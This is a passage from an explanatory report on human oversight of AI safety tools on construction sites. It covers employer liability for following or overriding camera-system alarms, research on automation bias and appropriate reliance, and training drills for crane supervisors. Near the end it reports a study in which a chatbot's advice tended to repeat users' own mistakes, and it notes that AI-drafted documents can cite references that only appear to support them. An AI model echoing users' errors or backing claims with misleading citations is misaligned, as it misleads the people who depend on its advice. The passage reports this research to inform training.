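A supervisor may be blamed for following an AI output that was wrong or for rejecting one that was right. Suppose someone walks under the load, the camera misses them, and the supervisor lets the lift continue. The law firm Morgan Lewis argues that an employer can't credibly use the lack of an alert as an excuse. Lawyers may also ask why nobody used their own judgement to overrule a low risk score. If the camera does detect the person and the supervisor dismisses the alarm, lawyers can ask why the supervisor ignored a warning.

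The system's records make the second accusation easier to support. After an injury, the injured person's lawyers may request the history of alerts and risk scores for that part of the site. A long run of similar alerts can help them argue that the employer knew about the danger. If nothing changed after those alerts, they may also argue that the employer consciously accepted the danger. Morgan Lewis warns that in places where courts can award punitive damages, such claims can reach tens of millions of dollars.

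An employer's decisions about the system can also become evidence. If the employer makes an alarm less sensitive so that people take the remaining alerts seriously, lawyers might later call this "willful blindness". If the software routinely overwrites old records, they may accuse the employer of destroying evidence. They may also ask why the employer installed the system on its flagship projects but not on the smaller site where the injury happened.

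Morgan Lewis cites no court decisions for these warnings, and it sells advice on the problems it describes. The warnings are better evidence of what lawyers are likely to argue than of what judges will accept. The basic argument is still plausible, because an employer that has received 50 alerts about the same walkway will struggle to claim that the danger was unforeseeable.

#### What an alarm log leaves out

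An alarm log can make a careful supervisor look reckless. In the previous section's worked example, the supervisor could cancel stops that only the AI had called for. Over 10,000 lifts, the supervisor would cancel about 446 such stops. About 437 of these cancellations (98%) would be correct, and the other nine would be missed hazards. If somebody were hurt on one of those nine lifts, a lawyer could show that the supervisor had cancelled hundreds of alarms. The log would show how many of those alarms were false only if someone had recorded what each check found.

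The 98% figure isn't a good defence either, since a supervisor who dismissed every such alarm without looking at the walkway would still be right 96% of the time. Investigators would learn more from how the supervisor checked, and whether the employer had given the supervisor enough time and a clear enough view to do it.

A supervisor who wrongly dismisses an alarm leaves a record in the log, but one who wrongly assumes that work is safe because no alarm has sounded may not. Supervisors who expect to be blamed could therefore protect themselves by obeying every alarm, while paying less attention when the system is quiet. They might then miss more of the hazards that the system fails to detect.

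#### Calling every decision a human one

Morgan Lewis advises employers to document safety decisions as human decisions that AI informed but did not control. This is reasonable if the supervisor really was free to decide. But if supervisors have to defend every dismissed alarm in front of their colleagues, the company has made it very difficult for them to overrule the AI, and its records may credit them with authority they hardly had in practice.

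The firm also recommends that supervisors and safety professionals keep the ultimate authority to stop work, change procedures and escalate concerns, whatever the AI indicates, but this list doesn't include restarting work. Elsewhere the firm gives them ultimate responsibility for decisions, which could cover a restart, but an operator waiting to restart work when the alarm is silent would still not know whom to ask for permission.

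### Whom workers blame for a faulty AI document

The closest figures on how many workplaces have settled these questions come from a survey about AI-written safety documents. In September 2026, TRADESAFE, an American company that sells safety equipment, surveyed 514 workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades. Only 18% said their workplace had a formal policy on who is accountable for an error in AI-assisted safety content (Tilo, 2026, *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?*).

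EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026) presents the same result as 82% of respondents saying that there was no accountability policy, but some of them may not have known whether there was one. Such a policy also differs from an order of precedence. It establishes who is responsible for a mistake, but a supervisor who thinks a lifting plan is wrong needs to know before the lift whether to follow it.

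Impressions of how carefully the documents were checked also varied by job. Among company leaders, 74% reported that someone independently reviewed AI drafts before use, compared with 52% of supervisors and managers, 36% of frontline workers and 23% of safety professionals. The respondents presumably came from many companies, so these figures don't show that leaders and workers disagreed about the same documents. Frontline workers also knew less about how their employers produced safety documents, which may help explain their low figure. That explanation is less plausible for safety professionals, because reviewing such documents is often their job.

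A supervisor who believes an expert has checked the plan will be inclined to assume there is a good reason for a strange instruction and follow it. If nobody has checked the plan, the supervisor may be the first person with any knowledge of the site to read it closely.

Thirty-six percent of respondents said they had seen an AI-generated safety document with a fault such as an outdated requirement or a missing step. One in five reported an adverse outcome linked to such an error, most often a near miss (11%), though 3% reported a serious injury. These are the workers' own accounts, and nobody appears to have investigated whether the document caused the outcome or whether AI introduced the error. TRADESAFE also benefits from publicity about safety failures.

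The survey included a small experiment on blame. Respondents read about a safety procedure containing a mistake, and TRADESAFE randomly varied whether a person had written it, AI had drafted it and a person had reviewed it, or AI had drafted it without review. When the scenario involved a serious injury, the share who blamed company leadership or the safety department differed across the three versions.

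| How the company produced the procedure | Blamed leadership or the safety department |
|---|---|
| AI draft, no review | 56% |
| Written by a person | 49% |
| AI draft, reviewed | 39% |

If all 514 respondents took part and the three groups were about equal, each had roughly 170 people. With groups that size, the difference between the unreviewed AI draft and the human-written procedure could easily be due to chance, but the 17-point difference between the two AI drafts probably isn't. Only 9% blamed the employee who handled the unreviewed draft.

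This finding is encouraging for supervisors who worry that they will take the blame for software somebody else chose. But the experiment measured what workers thought about an imaginary case, and a manager, an inspector or a court might judge a real one differently. The experiment also used a scenario in which the mistake was already in the document, so it didn't test what respondents would think of a supervisor who noticed a strange instruction and followed it anyway, or one who ignored a correct instruction because AI had written it.

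The lower figure for the reviewed draft could also be bad news for some supervisors, because a review may shift part of the blame from leadership and the safety department to the reviewer. On a small site, the reviewer could well be the supervisor, who may have had ten minutes to read a 40-page lifting plan before work began. A manager who asks a supervisor to sign such a plan should make clear whether the signature means the supervisor has received the plan or has checked that it is safe.

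## Why people follow wrong outputs and reject right ones

A supervisor with ten minutes to read a 40-page lifting plan will probably accept most of it, mistakes included. The same supervisor may dismiss the fifth camera alarm of the morning without checking it, even if that one is correct. Telling supervisors to trust the software less after the first error, or more after the second, is not much use if they can't tell which outputs are wrong.

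### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance depends on telling right outputs from wrong ones, so an employer can't measure it by asking supervisors how much they trust the camera system. Trust is an attitude, and people don't always act on it. In an experiment described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated willingness to rely on an AI system explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice.

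An alarm log can show that a supervisor obeys the system, but a supervisor who obeys every alarm also obeys the false ones. Counting how often the supervisor and the AI agree isn't much more useful, because both may be wrong, or the supervisor may have reached the right answer without help.

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance. Nearly half used a pair of measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. The participant first makes a judgement alone, then sees the AI's answer and makes a final decision. The measures leave out cases where the participant and the AI agreed from the start, because such cases don't clearly show whether the participant relied on the AI (*Knowing About Knowing*, 2023).

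- Relative AI reliance covers the cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI was right. It is the share in which the person switched.
- Relative self-reliance covers the cases in which the person was first right and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the person held firm.

Suppose a contractor stages 100 lifts with dummies. Before each one, the supervisor writes down whether anyone is under the load, then sees the AI camera system's output and makes a final decision. The supervisor's first answer and the AI's output are both right on 70 lifts and both wrong on 5. Only the AI is right on 15 lifts, and the supervisor switches to the AI's answer on 9 of them. Only the supervisor is right at first on the other 10, and the supervisor keeps that answer on 4.

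The table compares this supervisor with three others who start with the same judgements, on the assumption that nobody changes an answer the AI agrees with.

| Supervisor | Switched when the AI was right | Held firm when the AI was wrong | Final decisions that match the AI | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one in the example | 9 of 15 (60%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 90 | 83 |
| Always follows the AI | 15 of 15 (100%) | 0 of 10 (0%) | 100 | 85 |
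| Never follows the AI | 0 of 15 (0%) | 10 of 10 (100%) | 75 | 80 |
| Always picks the right side | 15 of 15 (100%) | 10 of 10 (100%) | 90 | 95 |

The first and last supervisors agree with the AI equally often, but one makes 17 mistakes and the other makes 5.

The contractor should calculate both measures separately for cases where the system raises an alarm and cases where it doesn't, because holding firm means continuing the lift when an alarm is false and stopping it when the system has missed a hazard. A supervisor who ignores every alarm would get a perfect score for holding firm against false ones.

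### Two forms of automation bias

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits, distinguish two kinds of error caused by automation bias. In an error of omission, people fail to act because the system doesn't alert them. In an error of commission, they act on a false output without checking it or despite evidence against it.

On the crane site, a supervisor makes an omission error if they miss someone under the load because no alarm has sounded. Stopping a lift for a false alarm is a commission error, but usually a harmless one. A more serious commission error would be an operator taking a wrongly green display as permission to lower the load.

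Some of the best-known experiments on these errors date from the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes one in which 80 students performed simplified flying tasks on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button when something needed a response. Half had an automated aid that announced these events. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

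The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six false prompts. The students followed 3.92 of them on average, and nearly a quarter followed all six, even though the correct reading was on the same screen.

Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it. An employer who looked only at these totals would see that the aid helped, but not that it made people much worse at noticing the events it missed. In the earlier comparison of orders of precedence, this loss of independence raises the number of missed hazards when either side can stop the work.

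Students followed most of the aid's false prompts even though they underestimated how reliable it was. On average, they thought it had announced 81% of events, when it had announced 94%. Students made more errors of both kinds if they believed that following the aid made them more accurate, or that it had taken over responsibility for monitoring.

Adding a second person didn't help either. In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 students worked alone and 48 pairs worked as pilot and co-pilot, with both responsible for monitoring. The pairs made about as many errors of each kind as the individuals. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to work through, so they are fairly comparable to a spotter who has to finish paperwork during a lift.

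Professional pilots can make the same mistakes. Aviation Today (2000) reports a simulator test in which the cockpit display gave a false message that an engine was on fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down anyway, though they later said on a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough reason to do so.

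### The Ohio State study of nurses

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University published a much larger experiment in June 2025. Morey and Rayo also helped write the design principles discussed earlier, including "defer to people". The participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses, according to the university's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025).

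Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely. A display showed the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results, and the participant rated their concern from 0 to 10. A good performance meant high concern for patients who were heading for an emergency and low concern for the others. The participants worked under four conditions:

- no AI support;
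- a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care;
- annotations that marked relevant data on the display;
- both the prediction and the annotations.

AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, but 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. The researchers measured how well participants' ratings separated emergency patients from the others. A fall of 100% therefore presumably means that participants were no more worried about the emergency patients than about the rest, and a fall of 120% would mean they were less worried about them.

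Nurses working by themselves easily handled some of the cases that the algorithm got wrong. Despite these complementary strengths, they didn't correct its mistakes when they worked with it, and instead rated emergencies as routine and routine cases as emergencies. The researchers' further analysis suggests that they didn't reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong, and were not being lazy or deliberately leaving the decision to the AI.

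Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, even when the annotated data didn't support the prediction. Annotations alone had an effect similar to that of predictions, but weaker. Rayo thinks the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed everything else on the screen. A crane operator's display could have the same problem if a large green panel sits next to live video of someone half hidden behind formwork.

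The figures cover the best and worst predictions, so they don't show that nurses do worse with AI on average. Nearly all the participants were students, and the results favor the researchers' own method of testing people and AI together, which they are promoting. But their main recommendation seems right. An employer that tests a camera system only by itself, or only on lifts it handles well, won't find out what supervisors do when it fails.

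Results from a hospital are more encouraging. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes CONCERN, a warning system that reflects nurses' worries about their patients. Patients it monitored were about 25% more likely to be moved to intensive care than those who had usual care. More transfers could mean earlier treatment or more false alarms, but lead author Sarah Rossetti argues that combining nurses' expertise with AI can save lives. Because the system starts from what nurses have noticed, it may be less likely to make them dismiss their own concerns. A building site could try something similar by letting riggers log worries for the software to take into account.

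### People and AI together

In the staged-lift example, the supervisor did better with the AI than alone but worse than the AI would have done by itself. This pattern is common in experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. Their 2024 review had covered mostly older kinds of AI. In both, they express differences in standard deviations so that they can compare experiments with different tasks.

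| Comparison | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI therefore tends to help people, but a person with AI tends to do worse than whichever of the two is better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the 2024 review, when the person was better alone, the combination beat both (+0.46), but when the AI was better alone, the combination did worse than the AI (−0.54). A plausible reason is that people who are better at the task are also better at recognising which advice to reject.

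The newer review also found better results when people and AI divided a task. On the crane site, the camera system could watch the ground below the hook while the supervisor concentrated on the wind, the slings and the route, and either could stop the lift. The review describes this finding as exploratory because the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

Several limitations make these averages hard to apply directly to a worksite. The results varied widely between experiments, and only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 review included the AI's performance alone. AI agents did most of the reviewing, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. A camera that detects people is also more like the systems in the 2024 review than like generative AI, although the newer review is relevant to software that drafts lifting plans.

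The averages also combine accuracy with speed and creative quality, and give a missed hazard no more weight than a needless stop. So they don't contradict the earlier finding that a site can miss fewer hazards by letting either the AI or the supervisor stop the work than by relying on one alone.

### Whether explanations help

A supplier may offer to solve the problem by having the system explain its outputs. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reports that explanations often failed to help people judge when to rely on the system, and sometimes made their judgment worse, because people trusted the system more whether it was right or wrong.

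In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who saw explanations with examples switched to correct advice more often than those whose explanations listed the features behind the AI's answer. But those shown examples were also less likely than people given no explanations to reject wrong advice.

The more recent *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised appropriate reliance slightly, by 2.1 percentage points when the AI combined its advice into a single recommendation and by 3.8 points when it gave the parts separately. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that AI helped people more when it gave explanations. In the 2026 experiment, however, participants rejected wrong advice only 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. These results are consistent with each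 other if explanations mainly persuade people to accept good advice.

When the system raises an alarm, evidence the supervisor can check is probably more useful than a reason. A still image with a box around the detected person would let the supervisor see at once if the "person" is a jacket on a railing. The image would not help when the system detects nobody, because there would be no box to check.

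### Learning to ignore alarms

More research has examined people who follow AI too readily than people who reject it. Of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 specifically measured over-reliance and 8 measured under-reliance. They list a poor impression of the system among the factors that have reduced appropriate reliance. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites Agarwal and colleagues (2023) for the claim that people discount AI when it is right. Overconfidence may be part of the reason, since *Knowing About Knowing* argues that an illusion of competence can hinder appropriate reliance.

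Frequent false alarms give people a more ordinary reason to ignore the AI's alarms. In the earlier worked example, the AI raises 585 alarms over 10,000 lifts, and only 90 of them (15%) are correct. At 60 lifts a day, the crew hears three or four alarms a day. If correct and false alarms come in random order, roughly one site in five (19%) would find that its first ten alarms, about three days' worth, were all false.

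The same camera system is silent on 9,415 lifts, and only 10 of those are hazardous. A crew that learns from experience will therefore find that silence is almost always right and alarms are usually wrong. It could easily come to trust the system's silence even when a lift is hazardous, and to ignore its alarms even when they are correct.

Ignoring alarms can do harm that the crew may not notice. If the crew comes to respond to 15% of alarms, matching the share that are correct, but can't tell which ones are correct, it would ignore about 77 of the 90 correct alarms. The supervisor might notice some of those hazards unaided, but the contractor would lose most of the camera's benefit.

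Reducing the false alarm rate can change what people learn. If the AI still detected 90 hazards but raised false alarms on 1% of safe lifts instead of 5%, nearly half of its alarms would be correct. A better camera position might achieve this, whereas raising the alarm threshold could make the AI miss more hazards.

Urging people to be more sceptical can make this problem worse. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that some methods of reducing over-reliance increase under-reliance, including "cognitive forcing", which makes people think for themselves before they accept the AI's answer. (The section on training returns to what employers can do about both errors.)

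### How far this applies to site supervisors

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used people without relevant expertise. Common settings were education, business and leisure. An experienced supervisor may well do better than a student on a simulator, but the cockpit test involved professional pilots, and Morey and his colleagues report that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from the AI's mistakes.

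The biggest difference is that a supervisor can often get new evidence, for example by walking over and looking behind the formwork, while the nurses in the Ohio State study couldn't go to the bedside. That should make wrong outputs much easier to detect if the supervisor goes. But nearly all the pilots who got the false fire message acted without using the other evidence available to them.

The students with the joystick are probably a fair comparison for a supervisor who has only seconds to make a stop decision. Their gauges stayed in the danger zone for ten seconds at most, and the tracking task took up much of their attention, as the radio and the hook do for a supervisor. A supervisor making a release decision may have several minutes, and the experiments are likely to exaggerate the problem if the supervisor uses that time to check.

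Knowing the crew could help or hurt a supervisor's judgment. A supervisor will take a radio call about a frayed sling more seriously if it comes from a rigger who rarely complains. But if the supervisor also knows that rigger is careful, he or she may assume that an alarm about him standing under the load is false.

The stakes are also higher on a real site. Raees and Papangelis describe evidence that people rely less blindly on AI when a correct answer is worth the effort, and the students had little to lose. But the aid in the simulator was wrong 12 times in just over an hour, while the AI in the worked example misses a hazard about once every 17 working days. Anyone would find it hard to keep looking for something that rare, especially when the camera system appears to be doing it for them.

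These experiments give contractors good reason to expect both errors, but they are poor evidence of how often the errors will occur. The percentages come from students and nurses, so a contractor shouldn't use them in a site's risk assessment.

### What the last word gives a supervisor

Neither AI could act on its own. The students could ignore every prompt, and the nurses could give any rating they liked, but many of them still repeated the AI's mistakes.

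Formally giving supervisors the final say lets them act on what they know without first persuading anyone that the software is wrong, and it lets the crew know whose decision to wait for. But it doesn't make a supervisor check a walkway when the system raises no alarm, or take the next alarm seriously after ten false ones.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that people can intervene only if they understand when action is needed and have the control to take it. A rule that the supervisor's decision prevails can give them control, but their understanding depends more on whether they have a clear view, enough time and some knowledge of what the system misses.

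## Training people to know when to disregard an AI output

Whether a supervisor has a clear view and enough time depends mostly on how the employer organises the work. Training can teach supervisors what the system misses, but that knowledge is not enough by itself. A supervisor who can list the camera system's weaknesses may still check the walkway from a spot where formwork hides half of it. Another may find someone under the load but give in when the project manager radios to ask why the crane has stopped. Training therefore also has to teach supervisors how to check an output against the site and prepare them to use their authority.

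*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites similar requirements for anyone who oversees an AI system: the power to intervene, access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A course can help with some of these, but it can't give supervisors the power to intervene if their employer withholds it.

### Five reasons to check an output

Supervisors can learn to recognise five signs that an output may be wrong. The table applies them to the crane site.

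| Sign | What to check | If there is no time |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has tested the system on this task or in these conditions, such as dusk or stepped ground | The supplier's list of tested conditions | Don't rely on silence; hold the lift until a spotter is in place |
| Something blocks the camera, or the lens is dirty | The live picture, the lens and anything newly stacked in front of it | Assume somebody is in the area the camera can't cover |
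| The output contradicts what a person can see | Whether that person can see the whole danger zone | Act on whichever one reports danger |
| The system lacks recent information, such as a frayed sling or a new delivery route | What has changed since the last update, and who knows about it | Hold the lift if the missing information could make it more dangerous |
| Somebody has recently changed the software or its settings | What changed, and whether anyone has tested the system since | Keep responding to alarms, but don't rely on silence |

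A sign of this kind is a reason to look, but it doesn't prove that the output is wrong. Dirt on the lens might cause a false alarm, but it might also hide a second person next to the one the camera has detected. All five signs are good reasons to distrust a green display. To dismiss an alarm, the supervisor also needs to confirm that nobody is under the load.

Checking an AI's output works best with information that doesn't come from the AI. Gaube and colleagues give the example of air traffic controllers, who can compare an AI system's conflict alerts with flight strips, which record the details of each flight, and with warnings from ground staff. On the crane site, a supervisor with a poor view of the load could check the AI's output with a rigger on the far side.

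Supervisors should be told when the software changes so they don't have to guess from odd behaviour. Safe Work Australia says the country's model laws require a business to review its safety controls before a change, such as a software update, that is likely to bring risks those controls may not handle. The business should tell every shift the result of that review before the next lift.

Nobody can work through five signs in the few seconds before a load passes over a walkway. *CRIOP* (Johnsen, Thieme and colleagues, 2025), a Norwegian method for assessing control rooms and cabins, including crane cabins, discusses the airliner that landed on the Hudson River after a bird strike. The pilots took two minutes to decide what to do, which the researchers consider an exceptional minimum for a decision under such pressure. A supervisor with ten seconds needs one well-practised response, which is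 to bring the load to the agreed safe state. The five signs can then help with the release decision.

### Bad reasons for dismissing an alarm

Training that covers only the system's faults could give supervisors excuses to reject its warnings. They also need to learn that confidence, habit and production pressure are not valid reasons to do so.

Confidence is a poor guide to when to disregard an AI output, because people can feel sure and still be wrong. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes an experiment in which 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells were of a type associated with cancer. Before they saw any AI output, almost half of their answers expressed high confidence (10% or lower, or 90% or higher), yet they classified only about 70% of the cells correctly. An experienced supervisor knows far more about cranes than these novices knew about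 cells, but can still feel certain without knowing what is behind the formwork.

Production pressure has nothing to do with whether the alarm is correct, since the concrete lorry will be waiting whether or not somebody is under the load. Habit is harder to argue against, because on a site like the one in the worked example, people who follow it are nearly always right.

Before disregarding an AI warning that someone is in a danger zone, supervisors could ask whether their reason would still be true if someone were standing there. If it would, it doesn't justify disregarding the warning. "We're behind schedule" and "it always does that" fail this test, but "I've walked round the formwork and the zone is empty" passes.

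A general warning to be suspicious of AI can't replace these lessons. TRR 318, a German research centre, reports a study by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images with advice from an AI that got worse during the experiment. Urging them to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

AI-written documents can mislead readers with references that only seem to support the text. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered medical questions alone and then with AI advice. When the advice came with a supporting citation, the share who switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one rose from 34% to 77%. But the share who kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong fell from 92% to 35%. A lifting plan that cites a crane standard could have the same effect on a supervisor.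 The reviewer has to open the standard and check that the clause applies to the crane and lift in the plan.

### Being told about failures and seeing them

A 2008 experiment suggests that letting people experience some of a system's mistakes helps more than telling them it makes mistakes. For *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised alarms, diagnosed faults and recommended repairs, and the students could check it against the underlying readings.

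The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for half of the students, and the researchers pointed out any that the students had overlooked. For the other half, it worked perfectly. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid detected the first nine faults, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

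| Error in the test | Met missed alarms in training | Only heard that failures could occur |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 18.2% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second | 18.2% | 22.2% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The groups were tiny, so 18.2% is probably two people, but the difference on the first missed fault is large. The students who had already experienced missed alarms also checked the readings more often while the aid was silent. Judging by the second row, the other group seems to have learned much of the same lesson from a single missed alarm. On a building site, someone might be under a load when that first alarm is missed.

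Experiencing missed alarms in training did not protect students from the false diagnosis. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, people who experienced false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't watch the system more closely when it gave no alarm. A crew that practises only with false alarms may therefore be no better at noticing when the camera misses someone.

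About a fifth of the students who followed the false diagnosis had checked every reading they needed to disprove it. Trainees have to practise deciding what the evidence means as well as collecting it.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The students' results fit that conclusion if "prevent" means eliminate, but they also suggest that the right practice can make one kind of error much less common.

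### Courses in AI literacy

AI literacy courses teach people how AI systems work, where they fail and how to use them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course, which included critical evaluation of AI output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

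Doctors who received the faulty advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Only half of the cases contained errors, so if the planted errors didn't affect the rest, the loss on the cases with errors may have been around 28 points. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the advice could be larger.

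According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), every doctor took the training first, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The trial therefore doesn't show that the course was useless, since untrained doctors might have done even worse. But a serious problem remained after 20 hours of training, and few supervisors will get that much.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial with 72 AI-trained doctors. One group saw ChatGPT's recommendations along with its general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw the recommendations alone. The trial changed the display rather than the training, giving doctors a sign of which recommendations to doubt. An employer choosing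 how to spend its money should consider both training and display changes.

#### Knowing more without deciding better

Shorter courses have had mixed results. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025) describes a randomised experiment in which some final-year high school students read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and its proper use. The students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions, and reading the text didn't reduce that share. According to a University of Warwick summary, the text also made students more likely to reject correct suggestions.

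*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 French pupils aged about 13 to 15 who solved science problems with a chatbot. Some had taken a two-hour workshop, where they learned why chatbots make mistakes and practised judging answers and asking again. Two days later, when these pupils had used a vague prompt that the researchers suggested, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for pupils who had not taken the workshop. Their final scores were also modestly higher. The school assigned whole classes to each group according to the timetable, so differences between the classes may explain part of the result.

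Pupils' ratings of their own thinking skills and attitudes to AI didn't reliably predict what they did. So a contractor that ends its course with a confidence questionnaire would learn little about how supervisors will behave during a lift.

In a third experiment, training people to use a chatbot improved its advice but not their decisions. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) asked 60 adults to rank items by their usefulness for survival, discuss the ranking with a chatbot, and submit a final version. Everyone watched a video about AI literacy between tasks. One group then learned ways to make the chatbot more critical, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the question, while the other learned general tips. The chatbot became less likely to repeat the first group's mistakes in the same positions, but that group's final rankings were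 no more accurate.

### Practice with feedback and deciding first

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports initial evidence that people can adjust to a system's accuracy over a small number of rounds if they get feedback on when it was wrong. It also notes that explicit feedback may be rare in ordinary use, because people often ask about things they don't know and may learn the right answer late or not at all. Supervisors likewise get late feedback or none after most missed hazards.

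*Tool and Trainer?* (2025) found that novices in cancer diagnosis who trained with AI help later got better at telling the AI's correct recommendations from its incorrect ones. The evidence that they got better at rejecting the incorrect ones is weaker, because the advantage appeared at one cutoff for what counted as a cancer diagnosis but not at another.

Practice can also make people more cautious without making them correspondingly better at the task. The novices who judged white blood cells saw the same AI's answers as cautious probabilities, more certain probabilities, or plain yes-or-no answers. Only those who saw the cautious probabilities later expressed certainty closer to their real accuracy, but all three groups improved about equally at classifying the cells, by 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. For a supervisor, feeling less certain is useful mainly if it leads them to inspect the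 formwork.

Trainers could also ask people to decide before they see the output, so that they form their own opinion. This resembles the "cognitive forcing" that can reduce over-reliance but make people reject more good advice, so employers should test it before depending on it. It has another drawback with chatbots, since Koyuturk and colleagues found that the more mistakes people made in their first ranking, the more mistakes the chatbot's advice tended to contain. A supervisor who wants a second opinion on a lifting route should write down a preferred route, keep it out of the prompt, and compare it with the chatbot's suggestion afterwards.

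### A drill for the crane site

The crane crew could practise this on 40 staged lifts, spread over several sessions. The contractor would close the walkway and use a dummy instead of a person. A trainer would control the alarm and could sound it when the danger zone is empty or silence it when the dummy is inside.

The lifts come in a random order, ten of each type. When the alarm sounds, the crew pauses as it would on a real lift, and the trainee makes the required check before holding or releasing the load. When there is no alarm, the trainee has to notice the dummy without help and call a stop. The table shows how many decisions three trainees get right when each follows a fixed habit. The pass marks are illustrative.

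| Type of lift | Right decision | Always obeys the system | Always goes against it | Stops every lift | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alarm | Hold | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Planted false alarm | Release after checking | 0 | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Planted silence | Stop | 0 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Correct silence | Lift | 10 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

All three would score 20 out of 40, no better than tossing a coin, and fail. The pass marks are higher when the dummy is under the load because a missed hazard is worse than a needless stop. A trainee who releases the load without checking should get no point even if the alarm was false, because the same behaviour would be dangerous on the next lift.

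*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also recommends evaluating responses to correct and incorrect outputs separately. Results from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* illustrate why. Participants followed 67.8% of correct advice with one version of a display and 77.4% with another. They rejected 43.8% of wrong advice with the first version and 35.4% with the second, though the researchers couldn't detect a real change in rejections. Because three quarters of the advice was correct, a combined score for following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice would have risen from about 62% to 67%, suggesting that people had become better at judging the advice.

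Ten lifts of each type give only a rough score. A supervisor who notices 80% of dummies unaided, like the one in the worked example, would reach 9 out of 10 on the planted silences about 38% of the time. One who notices 95% would fail about 9% of the time. The contractor should use early results to decide what each person needs to practise, and combine the scores from several drills before judging anyone.

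The drill also has to test whether trainees are ready to use their authority. On some lifts, a colleague could play a delivery driver who keeps asking how much longer the crew will take. On others, the most junior rigger could call a stop. The trainer records whether the trainee skips the check or overrules the rigger to save time.

Some planted errors should have a cause the trainee can find, such as a smear on the lens or a changed setting, and some should have no cause they can find. Otherwise trainees may learn that an output is safe to follow whenever they can't find anything wrong with the system.

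After each session, the trainer should replay the footage and explain every planted error. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) notes that novices may gain little from an assistant's errors unless somebody explains them. It also cites research finding that mixing several rules in practice helps people learn which one applies. This is another reason to vary the order.

Trainees should know that the drill contains far more errors than real work. Real misses are too rare to practise on, so in half of the drill cases where the AI gives no warning, there is a hazard it should have flagged. The contractor can find realistic scenarios by asking the crew what has nearly gone wrong. Johnsen and colleagues recommend working through scenarios with experienced operators, designers and managers together, since the way people do a job may differ from the written procedure.

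### Keeping the ability to spot hazards

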